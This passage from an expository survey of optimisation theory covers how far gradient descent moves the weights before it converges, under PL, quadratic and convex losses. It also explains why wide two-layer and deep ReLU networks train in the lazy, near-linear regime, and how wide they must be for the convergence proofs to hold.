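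Bolte, Daniilidis, Ley and Mazet had already proved the result for the flow in 2010, in *Characterizations of Łojasiewicz inequalities*, as a special case of a theorem about a wider class of functions. The version for gradient descent was new.

Gupta and colleagues also give a cruder bound that needs only a rate of convergence. A step taken at distance D from the set of solutions has length at most ηSD. If each step shrinks that distance by at least a fraction c, the step lengths from there on are no larger than the terms of a geometric series that sums to (ηS/c)D. For a strongly convex loss with small steps, c = ημ and the bound on the ratio is κ again. Like the looser bound for squared loss, it combines the longest possible steps with the slowest possible convergence.

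### Two curvatures, by hand

Even √κ can be far too pessimistic. Take the loss

ℒ(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

which has its minimum at the origin and curvatures of 100 and 1, and start at (1, 1). Gradient flow gives x = e^(−100t) and y = e^(−t). Eliminating t leaves the curve x = y¹⁰⁰, whose length is

∫₀¹ √(1 + (100y⁹⁹)²) dy ≈ 1.95

The straight line to the origin has length √2 ≈ 1.41, so the path ratio is 1.38.

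At t = 0.046, x has fallen to 0.01 while y is still 0.955. The path therefore runs almost parallel to the x-axis, turns, and follows the y-axis to the origin. A path exactly along the two sides of the square would have length 2, and the flow's path is 0.05 shorter because it cuts the corner. Making the curvatures more unequal sharpens the corner but cannot lengthen the path beyond 2.

| Ratio of curvatures, κ | Path length | Path ratio | Upper bound on the ratio, √κ |
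|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.95 | 1.38 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 100 |

For κ = 100 the bound is loose because it assumes the slowest possible progress along the whole path. The PL condition guarantees that √ℒ falls by at least 0.71 per unit of distance. Over the first unit, √ℒ falls from 7.1 to about 0.7, and progress is as slow as the guaranteed minimum only on the second side of the square.

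### Quadratic losses turn few corners

A quadratic loss with more than two curvatures can produce more corners. The weights approach their final value along each direction of curvature without turning back, so the path is no longer than the sum of the distances in the separate directions. With q nonzero curvatures, that sum is at most √q times the straight-line distance. For linear regression, q is at most the number of examples, n, however many parameters the model has. With a million weights and 100 examples, the path ratio is therefore at most 10.

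The other bound that Gupta and colleagues prove for quadratics does not depend on q. The path ratio is at most

1 + 2.5√(log κ)

where log is the natural logarithm. To see why, sort the curvatures into bands that each cover a factor of 2, which takes about log₂κ bands. Directions in the same band shrink at similar speeds, so the path crosses them together, roughly along a diagonal. Each band adds at most twice the straight-line distance in its own directions. The squares of these distances add up to D², so the distances themselves add up to at most √(log₂κ) × D. Doubling this gives about 2.4√(log κ), which Gupta and colleagues round up to 2.5, and the extra 1 covers the very beginning and end of the path.

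For κ = 1,000,000, this bound limits the ratio to 10.3, compared with 1,000 from √κ. Finite steps add at most 1 to the bound if the step size is at most the usual 1/S. κ hardly matters if all the nonzero curvatures but one are equal. The formula behind the bound then gives a ratio of at most 2, but the path lies in a plane and the ratio actually stays below √2, as in the table.

The order √(log κ) is the best possible. Gupta and colleagues construct a quadratic whose curvatures are 1, 11, 121 and so on, far enough apart that the flow nearly converges in one direction before it makes much progress in the next. With q directions, the path ratio from a suitable start is at least 0.7√q. With a hundred directions, the condition number is about 10¹⁰³, but the ratio is still only between 7 and 10.

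### Along the edges of a cube

If a loss satisfies only the PL condition, the detour can be much longer for the same κ. In a p-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the straight line between opposite corners has length √p, but a route along the edges that changes each coordinate once has length p. Gupta and colleagues designed a loss on which gradient flow approximately follows such a route.

The loss is the sum of p copies of a one-variable function g, one for each weight:

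- Between 0 and 0.5, g(x) = x², a bowl with its minimum at 0.
- From 0.5 to 1 − 1/p, g keeps rising but flattens out.
- Beyond 1 − 1/p lies a long, almost level shelf with slope 2/p.

(Still farther out g curves upwards again to preserve the PL condition, but the weights never go there.)

One weight starts at 0.5, another at the edge of the shelf, and the rest are evenly spaced along the shelf. As the weight at 0.5 drops to nearly zero, the one at the edge drops to 0.5, and each of the rest moves one place toward the edge. The sequence then repeats, starting with the weight now at 0.5.

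In each round some weight moves at least 0.3, so the path is at least 0.3(p − 1) long. The straight line from the start to the solution is at most √(2p) log p long, because even the last weights in the queue start fairly close to 1. For p ≥ 6, these bounds give a path ratio of at least √p/(6 log p).

The shelf determines the condition number κ. The slope there is only 2/p while the excess loss is of order 1, so the PL constant is about 1/p². The largest curvature is 2, so κ is at most 3p². The ratio therefore grows like √p, or κ^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. In general, for κ ≥ 216, there is a loss and a starting point for which the path ratio is at least the smaller of √p/(6 log p) and κ^(1/4)/(6 log κ).

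In a quadratic, weights can move one after another only if each has much smaller curvature than the one before it. Each additional weight therefore multiplies κ by a constant. On the shelf, later weights move later because they start farther out, so κ grows only as the square of the number of weights.

The construction also limits how much the β/α bound can be improved for squared loss. The function is half a sum of squares, with residuals √(2g(θᵢ)), and the singular values of the residuals' Jacobian lie between √μ and √S along the path. So β/α is at most √κ, and the path ratio is therefore at least of order √(β/α), again up to logarithmic factors.

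### Between κ^(1/4) and √κ

The worst path ratio under the PL condition therefore lies between order κ^(1/4)/log κ and order √κ. With its explicit constants, the lower bound exceeds 1 only when κ is above about 10⁸, so it gives no information at ordinary condition numbers. In simulations, the construction behind the lower bound produced a larger ratio of about 3κ^(1/4)/log κ. At κ = 10⁸ that is 16, while the upper bound is 10,000. The simulations also indicate that this construction cannot reach √κ, so raising the lower bound to order √κ would need a different one.

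The gap appears to be still open in late 2026. Yue, Fang and Lin (2022) proved in *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* that any method using only gradients and loss values needs at least order κ log(1/ε) gradient evaluations to bring the worst PL loss within ε of its minimum. Gradient descent achieves this, so it is optimal up to a constant. But the number of steps does not determine their total length, since the steps may shrink quickly. Ryu (2026), in *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer*, cites Gupta and colleagues among the work on path length, but his own theorem is about momentum, which can make a path infinitely long.

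Less is known about strongly convex losses. The shelf in the cube construction is not strongly convex, and Gupta and colleagues knew of no lower bound for strongly convex losses that grows like a power of κ. Their best general upper bound is √κ. They reduce it to 2 + log κ for sums of strongly convex one-variable functions whose second derivatives never decrease. They suspect that √κ may be loose for strongly convex losses in general, which would fit both this result and the one for quadratics.

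### Convexity without a condition number

A loss can be convex without satisfying the PL condition for any μ, in which case there is no κ to use in a bound. Convexity still restricts the shape of the path. A curve is self-contracted if, for any three points A, B and C that it passes in that order, B is at least as close to C as A is. Moving along such a curve therefore never increases the distance to any point still ahead on it.

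Gradient flow on a convex loss always has this property. Any later point C on the path has a loss no higher than the current one, so it lies in the set of all points with loss no higher than the current one. This set is convex, and the negative gradient points into it at right angles to its boundary. The negative gradient therefore makes an angle of at most 90° with the direction to C, so the distance to C cannot increase. The argument only requires these sets to be convex, a condition called quasiconvexity that is weaker than convexity of the loss.

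*Asymptotic behaviour of self-contracted planar curves and gradient orbits of convex functions* (Daniilidis, Ley and Sabourau, 2008) introduced the term "self-contracted" and proved that every bounded, continuous self-contracted curve in the plane has finite length. This isn't obvious, because even in the plane, some convex functions have gradient flows that circle the minimum infinitely many times.

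Paolo Manselli and Carlo Pucci had already bounded the length of such curves in any number of dimensions in 1991, but their proof assumed that the length was finite. *Rectifiability of Self-contracted curves in the Euclidean space and applications* (Daniilidis, David and colleagues, 2012) removed that assumption. *On steepest descent curves for quasi convex families in R^n* (Longinetti, Manselli and Venturi, 2013) also proved that the length is finite, by tracking the average width of the region the curve spans.

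The bounds grow very fast with dimension. In *A Nearly-Linear Bound for Chasing Nested Convex Bodies*, Argue, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) state Manselli and Pucci's constant explicitly, as a multiple of the diameter of any convex set that contains the curve. This multiple is about 6 in two dimensions, 21 in three and more than 700,000 in ten. Gupta and colleagues simplify the bound for gradient flow in p dimensions to 2^(2p log p) times the displacement. The displacement may exceed the distance to the nearest minimiser, since a convex loss can have many minimisers and the flow need not converge to the closest one.

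They also gave the first such bound for gradient descent on convex losses. With steps of at most 1/S, the sequence of weights is self-contracted, but the path formed by joining them with line segments may not be, so the theorems about curves do not apply directly. They used a different argument to get a bound of 2^(10p²), or 2^(4p log p) if the steps are smaller by a factor of 2√p.

Nobody has shown that convex losses need paths anywhere near this long. The worst example Gupta and colleagues give has a ratio of order √p. They show that √p is also an upper limit when the loss is a sum of quasiconvex functions, each of a single weight, because each weight then moves steadily towards its own minimum.

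There are hints that the general case could be much worse. Argue and colleagues study a rule that moves through a sequence of shrinking convex sets, always going to the nearest point of the next set. This rule also traces a self-contracted curve, and they announced a proof that its path can be longer than the direct route by a factor exponential in the dimension. Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant (2018), in *Self-contracted curves are gradient flows of convex functions*, proved that a smooth enough curve with a slightly stronger form of the property is always the gradient flow of some convex function. The theorem doesn't cover the paths in the shrinking-set problem because they have corners, but rounding the corners might produce exponentially long gradient flows. In infinitely many dimensions, the length can be infinite. *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions* (2023)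 recounts an example of this in which the flow never settles at a limit.

For a linear model with a convex loss, the weights move only within the row space of the data, so the number of examples n can replace the number of parameters p in the bound. But even with 100 examples the bound is astronomically large, and for neural networks the loss is not convex.

### Does gradient descent take the shortest path?

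Oymak and Soltanolkotabi put "shortest path" in their title with a question mark, and their abstract describes a "near direct route" to the solution. In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the nearest solution, but its path there may bend sharply, as the two-curvature example shows. For nonlinear models, the theorem guarantees only that the path ratio is at most β/α, or 4β/α with larger steps.

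If β is twice α, then with small steps the path is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one, and "near direct" is a fair description. If β/α is 1,000, the theorem permits a path a thousand times as long as the shortest one. The guarantee also weakens as the dataset grows, because adding examples never improves the conditioning of J.

The path can be fairly direct even when the problem is poorly conditioned. In linear regression with β greater than α, the longest path that α and β allow never occurs together with the nearest solution they allow. When β/α is 1,000, for example, κ is a million but the path ratio is at most 10.3. A network whose Jacobian barely changes during training behaves much like a linear regression, so its path is probably about as direct, although the theorem for quadratics does not cover it. The cube construction shows that detours can grow as a power of κ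 once the Jacobian changes substantially.

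## Why does a wider network need to change each weight less?

The clearest proofs that a network's Jacobian can stay nearly constant during training concern wide networks with a single hidden layer. These have two layers of weights, so the literature calls them two-layer networks. The output is

f(x; W) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x)

where x is an input with d features, scaled to length 1, and σ is the activation function. Hidden unit r has a weight vector wᵣ, whose d entries start as independent standard normal numbers, and a sign aᵣ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training changes the weight vectors and leaves the signs alone, so there are p = md trainable weights.

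Before training, the m terms of the sum have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum has a typical size of order √m. Dividing by √m gives starting predictions of order 1 at any width. The changes that training makes add up, because gradient descent takes each unit's sign into account and moves its weights in the direction that reduces the error. Each unit therefore has to supply only about 1/m of the total change in the output. Because the sum is already divided by √m, a unit can do this by moving its weights a distance of order 1/√m. Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, describe the same contrast between random starting weights that cancel and learned changes that act together.

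### A ReLU network with one training example

Suppose the network uses the most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z). A unit with weights w is active on an input x if w · x is positive; otherwise its output and gradient are zero. Suppose also that there is one training example and that the starting prediction is 1 below its label.

About half the units are active. Each moves the same distance s along the direction of x, forwards if its sign is positive and backwards if negative, and so raises the output by s/√m. Together they raise it by (m/2) × s/√m = s√m/2. This must equal 1, so s = 2/√m. The total displacement is s√(m/2) = √2, whatever the width.

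| Hidden units m | Movement of each active unit | Total displacement | Units that switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.41 | about 4 (4%) |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.41 | about 40 (0.4%) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1.41 | about 400 (0.04%) |

The last column shows the units that switch off during training, which the calculation leaves out. Training lowers w · x for an active unit with a negative sign, and if w · x started below s, it reaches zero and the unit switches off before training ends. The number of such units grows with the width, but their share of the network shrinks, so the calculation becomes more accurate as the network gets wider.

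### The kernel matrix is an average over units

With n examples, the derivative of the i-th prediction with respect to wᵣ is aᵣσ′(wᵣ · xᵢ)xᵢ/√m. Multiplying the derivatives for two examples and summing over units gives the entries of the tangent kernel matrix:

(J Jᵀ)ᵢⱼ = (xᵢ · xⱼ) × (1/m) Σᵣ σ′(wᵣ · xᵢ) σ′(wᵣ · xⱼ)

The signs drop out because their squares are 1. At the start of training, the terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches a fixed value as m grows. The matrix therefore approaches a limit, H∞, whose smallest eigenvalue is λ₀.

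For ReLU, the average is the fraction of units that are active on both inputs. If φ is the angle between the inputs, this fraction tends to (π − φ)/2π. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the resulting entry of H∞ as (xᵢ · xⱼ)(π − φ)/2π. Every diagonal entry is ½, so the average eigenvalue is ½ and λ₀ cannot exceed it. λ₀ equals ½ when all the inputs are perpendicular. For two inputs, it is 1/3 when they are 60° apart, 0.035 at 10° and 0.003 at 1°.

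Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) prove in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. They also show that, with a width of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ), the starting matrix differs from H∞ by at most λ₀/4 in spectral norm, with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest eigenvalue of the starting matrix is then at least ¾λ₀.

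### Total displacement and each unit's share

The singular values of J are the square roots of the eigenvalues of J Jᵀ. Suppose for now that the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 throughout training. The path-length bound for gradient flow, ‖r₀‖/α, then becomes

path length ≤ √2 ‖r₀‖/√λ₀

This does not depend on the width unless ‖r₀‖ does. For ReLU, each starting prediction has a mean square of ½, so if the labels are all ±1, ‖r₀‖² averages 1.5n at every width. Keeping this average constant requires the random signs. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) extends such proofs to networks that solve differential equations, and notes that a direct worst-case estimate of the starting error can grow like √m. Output weights that average zero instead give a bound that holds with high probability and does not depend on the width.

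Liu, Zhu and Belkin stress in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) that the displacement cannot shrink to zero either. This is because every solution is at least ‖r₀‖/β from the starting point, and β is at most √n for ReLU.

The m units share this displacement, so the root-mean-square movement of a unit is at most √2‖r₀‖/√(λ₀m). For example, with 100 training examples with labels ±1, 100 input features and λ₀ = 0.1, the total displacement is at most about 55. In a network of a million units, the root-mean-square movement per unit is then at most 0.055, while each unit's weight vector starts with a length of about 10.

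It remains to prove that the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2. The proof is much easier for smooth activation functions than for ReLU.

### Smooth activations need a width of order n²/λ₀²

Suppose the second derivative of σ is never larger than M in absolute value. If unit r moves by Δwᵣ, then σ′(wᵣ · xᵢ) changes by at most M|Δwᵣ · xᵢ|, and the corresponding block of the Jacobian changes by at most that amount divided by √m. Squaring these changes and adding them over all units and examples gives the Lipschitz constant that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, use:

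K ≤ M‖X‖/√m ≤ M√(n/m)

The largest singular value of the data matrix, ‖X‖, is at most √n because each input has length 1. So the Jacobian changes more slowly with distance as the network gets wider, and the distance the weights have to travel stays the same.

The sufficient condition from the first-exit argument was 4K‖r₀‖ ≤ σ₀². Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that σ₀² is at least λ₀/2 with probability at least 1 − 1/n, provided that m is at least of order n log n/λ₀. If ‖r₀‖ = C√n, the condition holds when 4M√(n/m) × C√n ≤ λ₀/2, which rearranges to

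m ≥ 64M²C² n²/λ₀²

This is for gradient flow. The version for gradient descent is four times as strict, which multiplies the required width by 16 but doesn't change its order.

The bound ‖X‖ ≤ √n is often pessimistic. It is exact if all the inputs are parallel, but for random inputs with n between d and roughly d², ‖X‖ is only of order √(n/d) and λ₀ does not shrink as n grows. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that gradient descent then converges once √(md) is at least a constant times n, so the number of weights, rather than the number of units, must be of order n². For 1,000 examples with 100 features, this reduces the width from about a million units to about 10,000, ignoring constants. The path length is at most of order √n and the starting weights have norm √(md), which is at least of order n, so the relative displacement is at most of order 1/√n.

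### ReLU units that switch on or off

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 where w · x crosses zero, so the Jacobian jumps there too and has no Lipschitz constant. Between jumps the Jacobian is constant, so it depends only on the activation pattern, meaning which units are active on which examples.

Li and Liang had already observed that in a wider network, fewer units change their pattern over a given number of steps. They compared the true gradient with the gradient the network would have if every unit kept its starting pattern. The two gradients agree for any unit whose w · x started far enough from zero on every example that it has not yet crossed zero. Li and Liang concluded that training finds a good solution while the weights are still near their starting values. In their experiments with 1,000 synthetic training points, fewer than 10% of the units changed their pattern, and the relative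 displacement stayed below 0.1. The trends were similar but weaker on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images.

Their theorem concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and the width it requires grows as the target error shrinks. No finite width therefore guarantees zero training loss. Du and colleagues removed this limitation for squared loss. Their theorem assumes inputs of length 1, no two of them parallel, and labels of bounded size. If the width is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ, gradient flow satisfies

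‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) ‖r₀‖²

for all time. The proof has four steps.

1. Count the units that could switch. Suppose every unit stays within a distance R of its starting weights. Then w · xᵢ changes by at most R, so a unit can switch on example i only if its starting value of w · xᵢ lay between −R and R. That value is a standard normal number, so the probability is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R.
2. Bound the change in the kernel matrix. Entry (i, j) changes only through units that switch on example i or example j, so its expected change is at most about 1.6R. Over all n² entries, the changes add up to at most 1.6n²R on average. By Markov's inequality, the sum is at most 1.6n²R/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. It is also an upper bound on the spectral norm of the change. If R = cδλ₀/n² with c ≈ 0.157, this norm is at most λ₀/4, and the smallest eigenvalue is still at least ¾λ₀ − ¼λ₀ = λ₀/2.
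3. Bound each unit's movement. A unit's speed is at most (1/√m) Σᵢ|rᵢ|, which is no more than √(n/m)‖r‖. While the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ₀/2, ‖r‖ decays at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2). Integrating the speed over time shows that no unit moves farther than R′ = 2√n‖r₀‖/(√m λ₀).
4. Combine the two distances. If R′ < R, the first-exit argument applies again. As long as every unit is within R of its start, steps 2 and 3 keep it within R′, so no unit ever reaches distance R and the bounds hold for ever.

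(The published version of step 3 omits the factor of 2, which does not affect the order of the width.)

Step 1 counts every unit that could switch, whether or not it does, so the bound holds simultaneously for all sets of weights within R of the start. This matters because the final weights depend on the random starting weights.

### The same proof for gradient descent

With finite steps, the proof becomes an induction on the number of steps. Du and colleagues assume that, after each step i up to step k, the squared residual is at most (1 − ηλ₀/2)^i times its initial value. A geometric series then bounds the total length of the steps, so no unit is farther than 4√n‖r₀‖/(√m λ₀) from its start. If the network is wide enough, this bound is again less than a safe distance R.

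For each example, most units started too far from zero to switch. Their contribution to the next change in the prediction is linear in the step and matches what the kernel matrix predicts. The few other units add an error in proportion to their number, which step 1 limits. Overshoot adds at most η²n²‖r‖² to the squared residual. When η is of order λ₀/n², these errors cancel at most half of the progress, so

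‖rₖ₊₁‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2) ‖rₖ‖²

and the assumption holds for one more step. The required width has the same order as for gradient flow. Du and colleagues also prove a version for gradient flow in which both layers train, at the cost of a logarithmic factor in the width.

One experiment tested the mechanism by training networks of several widths on 1,000 random points with random labels. In the wider networks, the loss fell faster, a smaller share of the activation patterns changed, and the unit that moved farthest moved less.

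### Where n⁶/λ₀⁴ comes from

The condition R′ < R is

2√n‖r₀‖/(√m λ₀) < cδλ₀/n²

Solving for m gives m > (4/c²) × n⁵‖r₀‖²/(δ²λ₀⁴). With probability at least 1 − δ, ‖r₀‖² is at most of order n/δ, and substituting this gives a lower bound on m of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

Four of the six powers of n come from step 2, which adds up the changes in all n² entries of the kernel matrix as if they combined to lower its smallest eigenvalue. The fifth comes from step 3, which allows for all n examples pushing a unit in the same direction. The sixth comes from the size of the starting error. Two of the powers of 1/λ₀ come from how long training takes, and the other two come from how small a change in the kernel matrix would invalidate the bound.

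For 100 examples and λ₀ = 0.1, n⁶/λ₀⁴ is 10¹⁶. With the constants included, labels of ±1, and δ = 0.1 in each of the three probability bounds, the condition requires about 2 × 10²¹ hidden units.

In practice, a network can fit its training data with only a few hidden units. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi trained two-layer networks, with ReLU and with a smooth activation, to fit 100 random labels. They varied the number of features and the number of hidden units up to 25 each and repeated every combination ten times. Training began to succeed once the number of weights, md, slightly exceeded 100, which with 20 features takes little more than five hidden units.

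Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept the structure of the proof but tightened step 2. The sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries is a loose upper bound on its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is also an upper bound, and it is smaller whenever more than one entry is nonzero. Because the units start independently, Song and Yang could show that every entry is close to its expected value with high probability, and then use the Frobenius norm. This makes R larger by a factor of n, which reduces the required width by a factor of n². If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, bounding the spectral norm directly removes another factor of n².

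| Result | Activation | Order of the width | For n = 100, λ₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-exit argument, any inputs | Smooth | n²/λ₀² | 10⁶ |
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Song and Yang, any inputs | ReLU | n⁴/λ₀⁴ | 10¹² |
| Song and Yang, nearly perpendicular inputs | ReLU | n²/λ₀⁴ | 10⁸ |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms. Song and Yang also recorded two open problems that Yin Tat Lee had proposed. The first is whether a width of order n is enough for ReLU, and the second is whether the number of weights, md, need only be of order n. Both are up to logarithms and factors that depend on the data, such as λ₀. The experiments with 100 random labels suggest that the answer to the second is yes for typical data.

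*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) analyses training without requiring the kernel to stay nearly constant. Its bounds depend on the network's depth and an effective dimension instead of the largest hidden width. The effective dimension is the larger of the input dimension and a bottleneck dimension.

### Infinite width: a constant kernel and a linear model

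Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. For fully connected networks of any depth, they proved that the kernel at the start of training, which is random in a finite network, converges to a fixed limit as the width goes to infinity. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays constant throughout training. With a constant kernel matrix Θ, the residual under gradient flow is exactly r(t) = e^(−Θt)r₀, as in linear regression.

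The second theorem requires a smooth activation function, takes the hidden-layer widths to infinity one after another, and covers any finite training time. According to *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019), later work extended it to unlimited time for squared loss. For a single hidden layer, *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by estimating that the kernel starts at order 1 and that its rate of change tends to zero. Jacot and colleagues point out that the change in each hidden unit's output vanishes in the limit, but the combined changes still let the lower layers learn.

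Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, described the same limit in terms of the weights. They compared a network with its linear approximation at the starting weights,

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

which is linear in θ but usually not in x. For squared loss, a small enough step size and a limiting kernel matrix with no zero eigenvalue, they proved that the outputs of the two models differ by at most order 1/√m at every time during training. The change in the kernel is also at most of order 1/√m, and the total displacement stays of order 1. Training in which a model behaves throughout like this linear approximation is known as lazy training.

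In the linear model, the displacement at the end of training is exactly √(r₀ᵀΘ₀⁻¹r₀), where Θ₀ is the starting kernel matrix. If the whole residual lies along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, this is about ‖r₀‖/√λ₀ in a wide network, so the earlier bound is tight up to a constant factor in the worst case. In the one-example ReLU network, where Θ₀ is ½ and the residual is −1, the formula gives √2 again.

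Lee and colleagues tested the scaling on networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images. As the width m increased, the relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell like 1/√m. In the middle layers it fell like 1/m, because the number of weights there grows like m². The networks matched their linear approximations more closely at larger widths and less closely on larger datasets.

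If each unit's weights hardly move, the first layer also continues to represent the data much as it did at the start. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (2025) uses Du and colleagues' bound to prove that if a two-layer ReLU network is wide enough, any number of training steps leaves the nearest-neighbour graph of the data unchanged. This graph links each data point to the points closest to it, with distances measured just before the activation function.

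### Small movement or small curvature?

Liu, Zhu and Belkin attribute the constant kernel to the small Hessian of the network's output, its matrix of second derivatives, whose spectral norm is of order 1/√m in a wide two-layer network of width m. They object to the common explanation that the kernel stays constant because the weights hardly move. They argue that the weights as a whole move a distance of order 1, and that this distance determines how good the linear approximation is.

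The Hessian is small because each hidden unit contributes to the output separately. The second derivative with respect to weights in two different units is zero, so the matrix consists of one block per unit, each of order 1/√m. Its spectral norm is that of the largest block, so it is also of order 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient, by contrast, is a sum over all m units of terms of order 1/m, so it stays of order 1.

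For the two-layer network with a smooth activation, the two explanations are equivalent. When each unit moves by about 1/√m, its first-order effect on the output is of order 1/m and its second-order effect is of order 1/m^(3/2). Over m units, the first-order effects add up to order 1 and the second-order effects to at most order 1/√m. One can describe this as small movements by many units, or as a movement of order 1 in a space where the output has little curvature.

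Liu and colleagues show that if a network applies a nonlinear function to its final output, so that the output is no longer a sum of separate contributions, the kernel can change substantially during training even though every weight moves very little. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally has a similar effect. They also prove that gradient descent converges for some wide networks with a nonlinear output, so training can succeed without a constant kernel.

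### The result depends on the 1/√m factor

The argument for lazy training depends on having many units and an output scale that lets small weight changes add up. More weights alone are not enough. A single ReLU unit with a million input features has a million weights, but however many features it has, for half of all random starts it is inactive on a given example and has zero gradient there.

The smaller change per weight also depends on the factor in front of the sum. If that factor is 1/m instead of 1/√m, each active unit in the one-example network raises the output by s/m, and together they raise it by s/2. To raise it by 1, each must move a distance of 2, however wide the network is, so the total displacement grows like √m. Bartlett and colleagues show in *Deep learning* that, with this scaling, the relative change in the first-layer weights stays above a positive limit even at infinite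 width. Du and Rangarajan (2022) remark in *Global convergence of Gradient Descent*, lecture notes on the ReLU proof, that the proof's bounds need the 1/√m factor.

Networks in practice usually have no explicit factor of 1/√m. Instead, their output weights start as random numbers of about that size, which gives the same starting predictions but different gradients. If the output layer also trains, the derivative with respect to each of its weights is of order 1. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) notes that the starting kernel then grows without limit as the width increases. The kernel is of order m, so the path-length formula gives a total displacement of order 1/√m instead of order 1. Lee and colleagues point out that both versions of the network make the same predictions throughout training if the step size for each layer is adjusted to the width. The distance the weights travel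 therefore depends partly on how the network is written, even when the learned function is the same.

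## How wide must a deep network be for the proof to work?

In a network with one hidden layer, every hidden unit receives the data directly, so a change in one unit's weights affects no other hidden unit. In a deep network, a change in the first layer alters the inputs to the second, which alters the inputs to the third, and so on to the output. For example, a chain of D one-unit layers without activation functions has the output f(θ) = θ₁θ₂⋯θ_D. If every weight starts at 1, raising each by 2% multiplies the output by 1.04 when D = 2 and by 2.7 when D = 50. A proof that training stays in a well-behaved region has to bound this compounding.

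The first proofs for deep networks of finite width appeared in late 2018. One of them required on the order of n²⁴ units in every hidden layer, where n is the number of training examples. By 2022 the requirement had fallen below n, though under different assumptions.

### Signals and errors in a deep ReLU network

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) studies ReLU networks with m units in each hidden layer. Each hidden weight is initially drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/m. Multiplying a vector by a matrix of such weights doubles its squared length on average, and ReLU then removes about half of that squared length. The signal's length therefore stays near 1 throughout the network.

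That is true of a typical vector, but each layer also stretches some vectors by a factor of about 2. If a vector could be stretched that much at every layer, it would grow by a factor of about a million over 20 layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that D layers together stretch no vector by more than a factor of order √D, which is about 4.5 for 20 layers.

These facts concern the random starting weights. Now suppose training moves each layer's weight matrix by at most ω in spectral norm. Some units will switch on or off, and the question is how many. The two-layer proof limited how far each unit could move, but here the limit applies only to the layer as a whole, so a few units could change a lot.

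The weighted sum that enters a unit typically starts with size 1/√m. A fraction of order t of the units start with sums within t/√m of zero and may switch easily. Any other unit switches only if its sum changes by at least t/√m. The squares of all the changes in the layer add up to at most order ω², so at most a fraction of order ω²/t² of the units can change that much. The two fractions are equal when t = ω^(2/3), so at most a fraction of order ω^(2/3) of the units switches. For ω = 0.001, that is about 1%.

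This count covers one layer whose inputs stay fixed. In a deep network the inputs also change, because units in earlier layers have switched. If few units switch in a layer, its output changes little, so few units switch in the next layer. But applying this argument layer by layer multiplies the constants each time, so the bounds grow exponentially with depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid this growth by tracking the switches and the output changes together. In their bounds, the fraction of units that switch is at most of order Dω^(2/3), and each layer's output changes by at most order D^(5/2)ω. As in the two-layer proof, the bounds hold for every set of weights in the region at once.

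### The common proof plan

Like the first-exit argument, the deep proofs combine good geometry near the start with a path too short to leave that region.

The good geometry includes a lower bound on the gradient. Let Δ be the smallest distance between any two training inputs, all of length 1. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that, near the start, the squared length of the gradient is at least of order (mΔ/n²) × L, where L is the squared loss. This is a PL condition, so in that region the gradient is zero only where the loss is zero.

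A single example produces a large gradient because neither the forward signal nor the backward error vanishes. With many examples, the contributions to the gradient might cancel, but separation between the inputs prevents this. Some units have starting weights almost perpendicular to the signal from one particular example. A tiny random difference determines whether such a unit is active on that example, but hardly affects its activity on the others. That example's contribution is therefore present or absent almost at random, while the other contributions stay nearly the same, so they cannot cancel it in both cases.

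The proof also needs to know that a step along the negative gradient lowers the loss. Standard theory gets this from smoothness, which ReLU lacks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker property that they call semi-smoothness. A step v changes the loss by at most

∇L · v + E√L ‖v‖ + S‖v‖²

where S is of order nmD² and E is of order D²√(nm) ω^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. A smooth function would have only the first and last terms. The middle term is the cost of units that switch. It cannot be made negligible by taking smaller steps, since it shrinks only in proportion to the step, as the first term does. It becomes small only when ω is small, so the proof works only in a small region.

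Finally, the path must be shorter than ω. These networks have no 1/√m factor in front, so the distance needed to fit the data shrinks as the width m grows. For any fixed ω, a large enough m makes this distance shorter than ω.

### Three results from 2018

With explicit powers, the width that Allen-Zhu and colleagues require is of order

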